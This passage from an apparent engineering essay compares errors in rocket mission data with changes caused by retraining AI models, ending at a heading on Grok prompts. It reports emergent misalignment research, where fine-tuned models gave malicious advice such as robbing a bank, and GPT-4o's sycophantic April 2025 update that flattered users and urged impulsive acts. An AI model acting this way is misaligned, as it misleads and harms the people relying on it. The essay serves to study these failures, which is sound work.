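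PASS would have flown normally with this error. The backup's guidance would have gone wrong only after the crew had switched to it, when they had no other system left. The PASS testers had not checked how the data arrived in the backup. Staff found the error on 22 March 1983, while preparing the simulator for STS-8 training, and programmers corrected PASS.

The third error was the old guidance mistake that new mission values exposed in 1987, though the values themselves were correct. The release for STS-5 had added the option of an emergency landing on the far side of the Atlantic. PASS already had a block of code that reset its guidance values, and an earlier programmer had put another check inside it for efficiency. The new release made the block run only if the crew had not chosen an Atlantic landing. Programmers should have moved the check out of the block, but they left it there.

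The I-loads for the following missions happened not to trigger the fault in PASS. On 4 March 1987, a crew using early I-loads for STS-28 simulated an Atlantic landing with all three main engines still running, and the guidance failed. This time the backup software would have saved the vehicle.

These errors appeared only in emergencies, so an ordinary simulated ascent would not have revealed them. NASA built the simulator to train astronauts, but the training also tested the software because crews repeatedly practised emergencies with their own mission's data. When the space station schedule shortened that practice, NASA presumably lost some of this unplanned testing.

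### The Titan IV launch of 1999

On 30 April 1999, a Titan IV rocket left Cape Canaveral with a Milstar military communications satellite and a Centaur upper stage to carry it to its final orbit. A misplaced decimal point wasted the satellite, which cost about $800 million, and the launcher, which cost another $433 million. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson reconstructs the failure from the Air Force's accident report.

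The Centaur's navigation unit measured how fast the vehicle was rolling and passed the measurement through a digital filter with five constants. One of these constants was wrong, which caused the mission to fail. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, had included the filter to stop the Centaur from reacting to fuel sloshing inside the satellite. The satellite's manufacturer later said the filter was unnecessary, but Lockheed Martin kept it for consistency between flights.

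In December 1997, the engineers who designed the constants listed them in a memo, which also gave the location of an electronic copy. When a software engineer began assembling the flight's data in February 1999, the electronic file was no longer there. The engineer had to collect more than 700 constants, some from files and some from paper, with no written procedure. The engineer chose another file as a starting point and typed in the five filter values by hand. One should have been −1.992476, but the engineer typed its exponent as zero instead of one, which made it −0.1992476.

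The engineer's supervisor did not check the typed values. One of the designers did check them, by comparing a printout with the memo, but the numbers were in different formats. The same number might appear as −1.992476 on one page and −0.1992476E+01 on the other, so the designer had to compare exponents as well as digits. The designer missed the mistake and signed the form. According to Leveson, the designer did not know that someone had typed the values by hand or that nobody would test them.

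Several other groups could have caught the error.

| Who checked | What they checked | Why they missed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin's quality staff | The sign-off form | They looked only for the right signatures |
| Honeywell, which wrote the measurement software | Its own program | It did not have the flight's data |
| Lockheed Martin's simulation laboratory | The flight software, with a file of the original design values | The file held the correct constant |
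| Analex in Denver, an independent checker | The flight software, with default constants | The default constants did not include the error |
| Analex in Cleveland | The design report | The report gave the correct constant |

Analex's Denver office did examine the flight's actual constants in two other ways. It checked that they fell within an allowed range, and it compared them bit by bit with the tables they came from. The wrong number passed both checks because it was within the range and also appeared in the tables.

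Both Analex and the simulation laboratory could have run their tests with the real values. Analex believed its simulation would not exercise the filter enough to be worth the trouble. The laboratory's founders had built it to use flight values, but after a series of company mergers its staff no longer knew this. After the accident, both organisations found that a test with the real values would have revealed the mistake. The quality staff had also rated the creation of constants as low risk because it had not caused problems before.

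### The warnings before launch

About a week before the launch, Lockheed Martin engineers at Cape Canaveral noticed that the roll rates were much lower than they expected. On Friday 23 April, one of them left a voicemail for the head of the design group in Denver and emailed her own supervisor, who was on holiday until Monday. The designers listened to the voicemail and rang the supervisor, who could not find the email at first. The head of the design group explained that the filter values had changed in the latest flight tape, so the roll rates should have changed too, and everyone accepted this. The designers never spoke to the engineer who had raised the problem or asked for a printout of what she had seen.

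The error could also have been caught on launch day. A rocket standing on the pad at Cape Canaveral turns with the Earth at about seven degrees an hour around its long axis, so a roll rate of zero had to be wrong. An engineer noticed the low readings and checked the gyroscopes, but the check used default filter constants instead of the loaded ones, and it indicated that the gyroscopes were sensing the Earth's rotation correctly. Another engineer saw the low readings but had no procedure for reviewing them and nothing to compare them with.

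### How one digit sent the Centaur tumbling

Leveson does not print the filter's formula, but a standard digital filter with five constants shows how a single digit could matter so much. Such a filter calculates each output, y, from the three latest inputs, x, and its own two previous outputs:

yₙ = b₀xₙ + b₁xₙ₋₁ + b₂xₙ₋₂ − a₁yₙ₋₁ − a₂yₙ₋₂

For a steady input x, the output settles at x(b₀ + b₁ + b₂) / (1 + a₁ + a₂). Suppose the mistyped constant was a₁. With the correct value of −1.992476, the filter is stable only if a₂ lies between 0.992476 and 1, so the divisor is less than 0.0076. With the wrong value, the divisor is about 1.8. If the Centaur's filter was of this type, the error made the output more than 200 times too small, and a real roll would have looked like almost no roll.

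The control software received a roll rate of about zero and steered accordingly. During the first of three planned engine burns, the Centaur began to rock back and forth, which set its fuel sloshing and disturbed its motion in other directions. The software shut the engine down at the wrong time, leaving the vehicle in the wrong orbit. The small thrusters then used nearly 85% of their propellant steadying it. About two minutes into the second burn, the Centaur lost control completely and tumbled. The thrusters soon ran out of propellant, and the vehicle was still tumbling during the third burn.

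The Centaur released the satellite into an orbit between 549 and 3,347 miles high instead of a circular orbit at 22,300 miles. The tumbling had also damaged the satellite. Controllers moved it out of the way of other spacecraft and switched it off on 10 May.

The Air Force's investigators could not find anyone responsible for the whole process of producing the software and its data. Unlike the owners of the Shuttle's I-loads, nobody on the Titan had to check the constants once they were in the navigation unit. The Air Force office in charge had cut its outside support for monitoring the software by more than half since 1994 because it considered the software mature and stable. That may have been true of the code, but each flight had new data.

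### Later launches

On 18 August 2011, a Russian Proton rocket with a Breeze M upper stage put the Express-AM4 communications satellite into the wrong orbit. Russia's space agency, Roscosmos (2011), reported that the Breeze M's timetable allowed too little time for turning its gyroscope platform. RussianSpaceWeb adds that one of the platform's rings hit the end of its travel, and the upper stage then lost its reference for direction. As on the Titan, a wrong number left the control system with false information about how the vehicle was moving, while the rest of the equipment worked as designed.

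The loss of 19 satellites launched on a Soyuz rocket on 28 November 2017 more closely resembles the STS-28 error. The rocket took off from Vostochny, a new launch site in Russia's far east, carrying a weather satellite and 18 smaller ones. After separation, its Fregat upper stage pointed the wrong way and fired its engine, and all the satellites fell into the Atlantic. Roscosmos' *Soyuz-2.1b Failure Investigation Commission Outputs* (2017) attributes the loss to a hidden flaw in the upper stage's algorithm. The flaw had not appeared in more than 60 Fregat flights since 2000, but none of them had used this combination of settings for the launch table, the rocket's direction and the upper stage's direction. The commission believed that the same rocket could have succeeded from the same site in summer, or if planners had chosen different areas for the discarded stages to fall in.

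Spaceflight101's *Previously Undetected Software Bug Potential Cause for Soyuz/Fregat Failure* reports that the rocket had to roll 174 degrees after lift-off. A Roscosmos official quoted in Interfax's *Nov 28 accident after launch from Vostochny caused by upper stage algorithm* said only launches from Vostochny could involve an angle of 180 degrees between the relevant directions. Angles near 180 degrees are a likely place for a fault, because a tiny difference determines which direction of rotation is shorter.

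Roscosmos officials also said that existing simulation methods could not have found the error. This claim should be treated with caution because the agency was explaining its own failure. The deputy prime minister in charge of space said that the findings could not be considered fully objective. Roscosmos also set up a separate commission to examine whether officials' decisions had left the mission incompletely checked, which it would have had little reason to do if no check could have worked.

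On 25 January 2018, an Ariane 5 rocket on flight VA241 veered off course within seconds of liftoff from French Guiana. The rocket has two inertial units that track its motion. Before launch, engineers must enter the direction the units are facing as an azimuth, an angle measured clockwise from north. The azimuth is usually 90 degrees for missions of this kind, but this flight had special requirements and needed 70. The European Space Agency's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) explains that both units received the usual value. The units would therefore have agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

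The rocket flew 20 degrees too far south, and ground stations lost its signal after nine minutes and 26 seconds. Arianespace (2018), the company that sold the launch, reported that the two satellites entered an orbit tilted 20 degrees from the equator instead of three. The orbit's height was nearly right and both satellites were healthy, so they could correct the tilt with their own engines, presumably using extra propellant. Arianespace said the launcher and its flight program had "operated perfectly". The mistake was in the specification for the flight, and the standard quality checks had not caught it.

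Before every launch, the Ariane team ran a test on a simulator of the rocket's functions. ESA says this test left out a few parameters "because of their nature", and its inspector general singled these out for better checking. Neither ESA nor Arianespace says outright that the azimuth was one of them, but it seems likely.

A much earlier American failure also came from using another mission's settings. *High Technology Systems with Low Technology Failures* (Craig, 2010), a NASA presentation on rocket software, describes the first two flights of the Commercial Titan 3. The first carried two satellites, and both separated successfully. The second, on 14 March 1990, carried only one. Engineers had not set up the software and wiring correctly for a single satellite, so the satellite failed to separate when commanded. The loss was $265 million, although a Shuttle crew later retrieved the satellite.

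### Which checks would have worked

These cases involve several kinds of mistake, and a check that catches one kind can miss another. A range check rejects values outside set limits. In independent data re-entry, a second person enters the data separately and a computer compares the two versions. Testing the load as flown means running the program with the exact data that will go on the vehicle.

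| Type of failure | Examples | Range check | Independent re-entry | Test of the load as flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Titan filter constant, Breeze M time interval | Only if the value is outside the limits | Yes, if the second person works from the original design | Yes |
| Wrong unit | Shuttle limit of 1.61 | Yes, if the limits are narrow and in the program's units | Only if the second person also checks the unit | Yes, if the test includes the emergency |
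| Wrong order | Shuttle wind values | Only if the swapped values have different limits | No | Yes, if the test includes switching to the backup |
| Valid value for another mission | Ariane azimuth, Commercial Titan settings | No | Only if the second person works from this mission's needs | Yes, if the test uses the value and checks the result against this mission's needs |
| Correct value that exposes old code | STS-28 values, Soyuz settings | No | No | Only if the test reproduces the triggering conditions |

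Range checks take little effort, but limits wide enough for every legitimate mission will also let through many wrong numbers. Craig describes the Titan's readings before launch as "in specification but out of family", meaning that they were within the permitted limits but unlike those from earlier vehicles. Comparing the new flight with old ones might well have saved the Titan. On Ariane, the same comparison would have done harm, because the wrong value was the usual one and the correct value would have looked suspect. Engineers can use earlier flights to find values to question, but someone who knows what the mission needs must still judge whether those values are right.

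A unit mistake may be too small for a range check to catch. The Shuttle limit was wrong by a factor of 32.2, but NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 over a factor of 4.45, the difference between pounds of force and newtons. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* relays the developers' explanation that an earlier team had correctly included the conversion in an equation without labelling it, and that the new team did not recognise it when they had to change the equation for a different thruster. The resulting files understated the thrusters' effect on the spacecraft's path. Engineers saw signs of this months before the loss but, as with the Titan, discussed them by email instead of using the formal system for reporting problems.

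Independent re-entry would probably have caught the Titan error, since two people are unlikely to misplace the same decimal point. But it cannot catch errors already in the source the second person works from. If the Ariane team had asked someone to re-enter the azimuth from the faulty specification, that person would have typed 90 as well. Bit-by-bit comparisons, such as the Shuttle's and Analex's, have the same limitation.

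Of these checks, only testing the load as flown could have caught every type of error, but it is also the hardest to do thoroughly. Testers have to choose the right conditions and get the expected result from a source other than the data under test. A simulation that took both its launch direction and its target orbit from the faulty Ariane specification might have shown a perfect flight.

Engineers cannot test every permitted combination of values in advance. Trying just the highest and lowest value of each of the Shuttle's 85 launch-day parameters, in every combination, would take 2⁸⁵ runs, or about 4 × 10²⁵. Showing that each value is safe within its own range is little evidence that unusual combinations are safe, and one such combination caused the Soyuz failure. Craig's advice, which he sums up with the engineering slogan "Test Like You Fly", is to test the particular combination that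 is about to fly, along with the emergencies it might meet.

### What standards require of loaded data

Standards for critical software now cover this kind of data explicitly. In 2011, the standards body RTCA revised the main guidance for civil aircraft software as DO-178C, which introduced the term "parameter data item" for a set of data that influences what a program does without changing the executable code. Developers manage each parameter data item separately, with its own versions. An I-load file would fit this description well.

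Under DO-178C, developers must verify that each value in such a file is correct, is consistent with the other values, and follows the structure and limits in the requirements. They must also show that their checks covered every element of the file. The Titan team's process would have failed this standard because it relied on signatures, which don't show that a number is correct, and nobody had tested the constants that flew. However, DO-178C applies to aircraft, so it would not have bound the rocket teams even if it had existed then.

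The guidance lets developers verify the data separately from the program only if they have already shown that the program correctly handles every data file that fits the defined structure and limits. Otherwise, they must test the program and data together. This requirement is sensible, but developers can wrongly believe they have met it. After more than 60 successful flights, Fregat's engineers had good reason to think that their algorithm could handle any valid set of launch directions.

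NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D (2022), require project managers to develop acceptance tests for any loaded or uplinked data, rules or code that affects how the software behaves. According to an accompanying note, these tests should cover abnormal situations as well as normal ones. Tests would have needed to cover abnormal situations to catch any of the three Shuttle errors. The rule is hard to meet for values that arrive as late as the Shuttle's launch-day settings, because a project has to prepare its tests long before it has the values.

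Neither document can make up for a mistaken requirement, because developers who check a value against the requirements will approve a wrong value if the requirements contain the same mistake, as the specification for VA241 did. After that flight, ESA's investigators recommended stronger end-to-end checks, which follow a mission's parameters through the whole launch campaign. Arianespace also promised extra consistency checks and a better process for writing the documents.

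## What changes when a learned model is retrained?

Investigators could trace the failure of the Titan launch to one mistyped constant. Retraining a model can change billions of numbers at once.

### One training step

Training consists of many small steps. In each one, a computer measures the model's loss on some examples and works out how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight were slightly larger. These results, one for each weight, form the gradient. The computer then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

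new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

Suppose a spam filter has two weights, both 0.6. It multiplies the first by the number of exclamation marks in an email and the second by the number of mentions of money, adds the results, and blocks the email if the total is above 1. A friend writes "I owe you money!", which scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the filter wrongly blocks it. An engineer trains the filter on this email, with a target score of 0 and half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for each weight is the error times the count, or 1.2 × 1 = 1.2. With a step size of 0.25, each weight falls by 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, from 0.6 to 0.3. The email now scores 0.6 and gets through.

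A scam that reads "Click now!!" has two exclamation marks and doesn't mention money. It used to score 1.2, and the filter blocked it. It now scores 0.6 and gets through too. The engineer never trained the filter on this scam, but the scam's score depends on a weight that the training changed.

In a large model, a small step changes any other output by roughly this amount:

change in output ≈ −step size × (gradient of that output · gradient of the loss)

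The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers pair by pair and adding the results. For the scam, this gives −0.25 × (2 × 1.2 + 0 × 1.2) = −0.6, as before. An output stays the same only if the sum is about zero, which is hard to arrange when the same weights are used for many purposes. Engineers could calculate the sum for any prompt they thought of, but not for every prompt that users might send. A real training run also takes many steps, and the gradients change after each one.

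### Retraining, fine-tuning and adapters

Full retraining starts from random weights, so the new model may share nothing with the old one except its design and some of its data. Fine-tuning continues training the existing weights, usually on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

Engineers can also freeze the original weights and train a small added module called an adapter. A common type, LoRA, adds a correction to each entry in a table of weights. The simplest LoRA adapter has one number for each row and one for each column, and the correction to an entry is the product of the numbers for its row and column, multiplied by a fixed scale. For a table of 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training sets only 10,000 numbers, but these adjust all 25 million weights.

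Adapters suit release control because removing one restores the original model exactly. But even a small adapter can change the model's behavior outside the subject it was trained on. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter of the simplest type on risky financial advice, and the model began giving harmful answers to harmless general questions.

A programmer who changes a line of code can search the program for everything that calls the function or reads the values it sets. The search may miss a connection, as it sometimes did on the Shuttle, but the program still contains it. The effects of a change to a model's weights can't be traced this way. The Shuttle testers' rule of concentrating on changed functions is also little help, because fine-tuning may have changed any of the model's functions.

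### Negative flips

Developers usually judge a new version by its average score, which can hide negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) traces the idea to two 2021 papers, one by Yan and colleagues on image recognition and one by Xie and colleagues on language. Sheng and Lu measured flips in five updates to small language models whose weights anyone can download. Their tests included MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems.

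| Update | MMLU-Pro: accuracy change (points) | MMLU-Pro: flip rate | GSM8K: accuracy change (points) | GSM8K: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

Qwen 2.5 answered 1,245 of the 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Qwen 3 got 365 of these wrong but correctly answered about 428 that Qwen 2.5 had missed, so the average score rose by 2.1 points. One of the 365 was a question about the loudest animal on Earth, which Qwen 2.5 answered with the blue whale and Qwen 3 with the howler monkey. On a GSM8K question about a teacher's weekly income, Qwen 3 gave a wrong answer consistent with counting one weekday instead of five.

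The MMLU-Pro rates probably overstate how much ability the models lost. The models had to choose an option without working through the problem, and the old versions were right less than half the time, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses. The GSM8K rates are better evidence, because a number like 7,425 is hard to guess.

Larger commercial models show the same problem. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive versions of several models to grade how well a passage answered a search query, and compared their grades with human grades. They kept the instructions the same and changed only the model. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, 2.3% of grades went from right to wrong, and between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, 28.0% did.

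Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct grades, but this doesn't fit their accuracy figures. On one of their two test collections, accuracy fell about 20 points, from 55.8% to 35.6%, while losing 28% of the correct grades would lower it by at most about 16 points. The figures are consistent if 28.0% is a share of all grades, which would mean that GPT-5 Mini got nearly half of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades wrong.

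The share of grades that an update turned from right to wrong also depended on the task's instructions. With a different method, which graded each passage against a list of questions, the same GPT update turned only 11.5% of grades from right to wrong. For the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the list of questions raised the share from 4.8% to 11.5%. A flip rate that a developer measures on one application may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

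### Training that keeps old answers

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises the main ways to reduce negative flips. In distillation, engineers train the new model partly to imitate the old one. They can also combine the predictions of several models, or set a limit on the flip rate and look for the best new model that stays under it. *RAGFlip* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Schumann and colleagues that mixes the old and new weights to reduce flips while keeping gains from the update.

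These methods generally involve a compromise, because keeping the new model close to the old one can also limit its improvement. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with image classifiers that have to learn new categories. Its method preserves the gap between the score of the correct old category and the scores of the other categories, so that a slight shift in the scores doesn't change the answer. According to the paper, this may leave the new categories poorly learned.

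Another option is to keep both versions and send risky questions to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this in three cases, giving the old version the 10% of questions whose answers looked most likely to flip. Accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points in one case, stayed the same in another, and rose by 1.8 points in the third, a gain of about three programming problems out of 164. They chose the signals used to pick out risky questions after seeing the results, so even this small gain may not occur elsewhere.

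*Beyond Learning* (2026) explores transplanting parts of a model to restore a lost ability without more training. This depends on the ability being concentrated in a few of the model's layers, because an ability spread through the whole network has no separate part to transplant.

### Emergent misalignment

Developers can look for negative flips by rerunning old tests, but training can also change behaviour on subjects that nobody thought to retest. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on computer code with security holes. The model started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

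OpenAI researchers repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They generated 6,000 questions on each of eight further subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked the copies 44 unrelated questions and had another model grade the replies. Bad advice on any of the subjects caused broad misalignment, and good advice did not. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because a reviewer is less likely to notice subtle errors in the training data.

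In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), for example, GPT-4o was trained on bad advice about car maintenance. It then suggested that someone who needed cash quickly rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader scores them.

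How often this happens varies a great deal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who tried to reproduce the effect in 12 open-weight models and found it consistently in only two. Harmless training data can also produce it. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes two models fine-tuned on harmless but odd preferences. Among their coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic tastes and 4.52% after training on toilet humour and similar material. The paper compares this with 4.01% in an earlier experiment with insecure code. A small test could easily miss rates this low, but they would matter in a product with millions of users.

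### Why the effect spreads

Wang and colleagues explain the effect by a change of persona. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognisable patterns called features, and searched 2.1 million features for those that had become more active after the bad training. The most influential one normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination.

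The formula for a training step suggests that training would strengthen such a feature because each step lowers the loss, whether or not the change is limited to the subject of the training data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that general misalignment reaches a lower loss and is more stable than misalignment on one subject alone. They got a model to learn only the narrow behaviour by adding a penalty based on how much its output probabilities changed. They also report that a group of experts surveyed in advance had failed to predict emergent misalignment.

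Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the model's internal representations from before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the training data. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ranking. When they told the original model to act evil instead of fine-tuning it, this pattern mostly disappeared.

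They also tried to repair a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a direction in its internal activity linked to misalignment. Removing a direction taken from the same model cut the share of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing one taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. This is evidence against the idea that one persona explains every case. It is still consistent with a weaker version, in which bad training strengthens different harmful features, mostly for prompts that resemble the training data.

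If the distance measure holds up, it could give testers something like the programmer's search by showing, before training, which prompts are most at risk. It isn't precise enough yet. Li and colleagues averaged the results over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for a single prompt are presumably less accurate. The measure also failed to predict the effect of rewording a prompt or adding random text at the end, although such changes could alter the answers considerably.

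*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the explanations for emergent misalignment remain contested. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that fine-tuning may partly overwrite the model's earlier safety training. In most of its experiments, misalignment grew as the model learned the narrow task better, and changing the training schedule did not produce a model that was clearly safer and had learned the task equally well.

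A developer who sees a clean test result after repairing a model should be cautious about how deep the repair goes. OpenAI brought the model trained on insecure code back to 0% misalignment with just 120 examples of secure code. Rao and colleagues saw a similarly quick recovery in their financial model, which then seemed to resist being misaligned again. But their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again.

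### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since May 2024. The one it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

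The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested many of them separately, and each had looked beneficial. One change added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

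Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2 points above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering one 3 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 point. If both signals stay the same but are weighted equally, the flattering answer wins by half a point.

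Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. Managers had to choose between the good test results and a few testers' impressions, and they launched the update. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". As with the low roll rates before the Titan launch, people had noticed a symptom, but their observation carried too little weight in the release process.

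The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each user's message, to limit the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which was possible only because it still had that version. The return took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

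OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The longer account, published on 2 May, announced new release rules. Behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement. OpenAI would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It had said little about this update because it expected the effect to be small, but it now promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

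These accounts are unusually frank, but they come from the company that made the mistake. OpenAI did not publish figures for how sycophantic the model became, or an experiment that removed the changes one at a time to find which mattered. Its explanation resembles Orr's account of the STS-41D timing error, which also built up over many changes, but Orr could identify the two software modules involved.

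*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a model that drops a correct answer under mere pressure from one that corrects a wrong answer when it receives evidence. Developers want to stop the first behavior without losing the second, but training against sycophancy can weaken both.

### The cost of keeping the old version

An owner who never updates a model keeps the old version's faults, and retraining often removes far more errors than it adds. On the school mathematics test, Gemma 2 missed 32 questions that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly, but it correctly answered roughly 500 that Gemma 1.1 had missed.

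Yu and colleagues similarly warn about going back to an older model. The update from Llama 3 to 3.1 turned 6.7% of grades from right to wrong, but returning to Llama 3 would do the same to 21.8%, because it would undo all the update's fixes. They note that owners may be tempted to go back because providers often cut the price of older models.

One advantage of the old version is that its owner has had time to learn its faults. The owner can leave tolerable faults, such as clumsy answers, in place and warn users about them, as the Shuttle's control board did with some known errors. This is a poor option for serious faults, such as dangerous medical advice.

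The Shuttle's board could also approve a patch that fixed one error and left the rest of the program unchanged. Developers can rarely do this by retraining a model. When OpenAI withdrew its April update, it removed the sycophancy, but users presumably also lost whatever the update had improved.

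## Which settings around a model can change its behaviour without retraining?

OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's sycophancy by changing the system prompt, not the weights. The system prompt is part of the served configuration, which is everything that determines a deployed model's output, including the weights, the text around the user's message, and the software and machines that run the model.

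Keeping a model's weights fixed is easier than controlling the software and hardware that run it, which can also change its answers. In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the model's file never changed, that every server ran "exactly the same software", and that he saw nowhere that "drift could happen". Willison (2024) reposted the reply on a programming blog. By August 2025, Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of hardware, and a fault on one of them was putting Thai characters into English answers.

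### From the question to the answer

Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot about a refund. The airline's app puts its system prompt before the question and adds descriptions of the tools the model can use, such as a booking search. It may also look up the refund policy and add its text. A filter checks the request, and a router chooses a model and a server. The server calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Another filter may check the answer before the customer sees it.

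A change at any of these steps can change the answer.

| Part | How it can alter the output | Does the model's version name cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Its instructions can affect every answer | No, although the app may have its own version number |
| Safety filters | They block a request or an answer, or trigger a switch to another model | Rarely, and then only the fact that filters exist |
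| Routing | The request may reach a different model or a differently configured server | No |
| Tools | They supply information and actions, and their descriptions become part of the input | No |
| Retrieved documents | They add outside text to the input | No, and the text can change without any release |
| Sampling settings | They make unlikely tokens more or less common | No, the app sets them or accepts the defaults |
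| Numerical precision | Rounding can change which token has the highest probability | Not reliably |
| Serving software | It organises the calculation and the stored conversation, and its bugs can corrupt either | No |
| Hardware | Each type of chip rounds differently and needs its own software | No |

Sampling settings affect how the next token is chosen. Temperature controls how much the choice favours likely tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, giving about 78%, 20% and 2%. Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With the original probabilities and a top-p of 90%, the third token could never appear.

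Many providers sell pinned versions, which are dated model names that they say will keep pointing to the same model. Such a name normally identifies a set of weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists other things that can change a model's output, including the system prompt, the precision of the stored weights, the low-level software and the graphics processors used. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) adds compiler settings and routing errors. A company that builds on another firm's model can record its own prompt, tools and sampling settings, but it has to rely on the provider for most of the rest.

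### A name that mentions the filters

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model under different names. *Behold Mythos!* describes one of them, Claude Fable 5, as the public version of Claude Mythos 5 with safeguards added. Customers could tell from the name that the model had filters, but what the filters did could change without a change of name.

According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model, went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and users were notified. Another safeguard weakened Fable's answers about building frontier language models without notifying users. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page document but not in its launch announcement. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this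 safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A day after the release, following heavy criticism, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, and the model's name stayed the same.

One argument for keeping the filter silent was that an attacker who sees a warning can keep rewording a request until the warning goes away. But silence also hides the filter's mistakes from honest users, who then can't report them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* suggests that such reports had helped Anthropic make its earlier filters more accurate.

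Filters can also make a test score hard to interpret. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when refusals by its safeguards counted as failures. On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable handled itself and 17.6% for those the router diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the router diverted about 15% of the tasks. Anyone using a science score in an assurance argument for a medical product would need to specify which of the two it was, and to test again if Anthropic adjusted the filter.

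### Three faulty prompts for Grok

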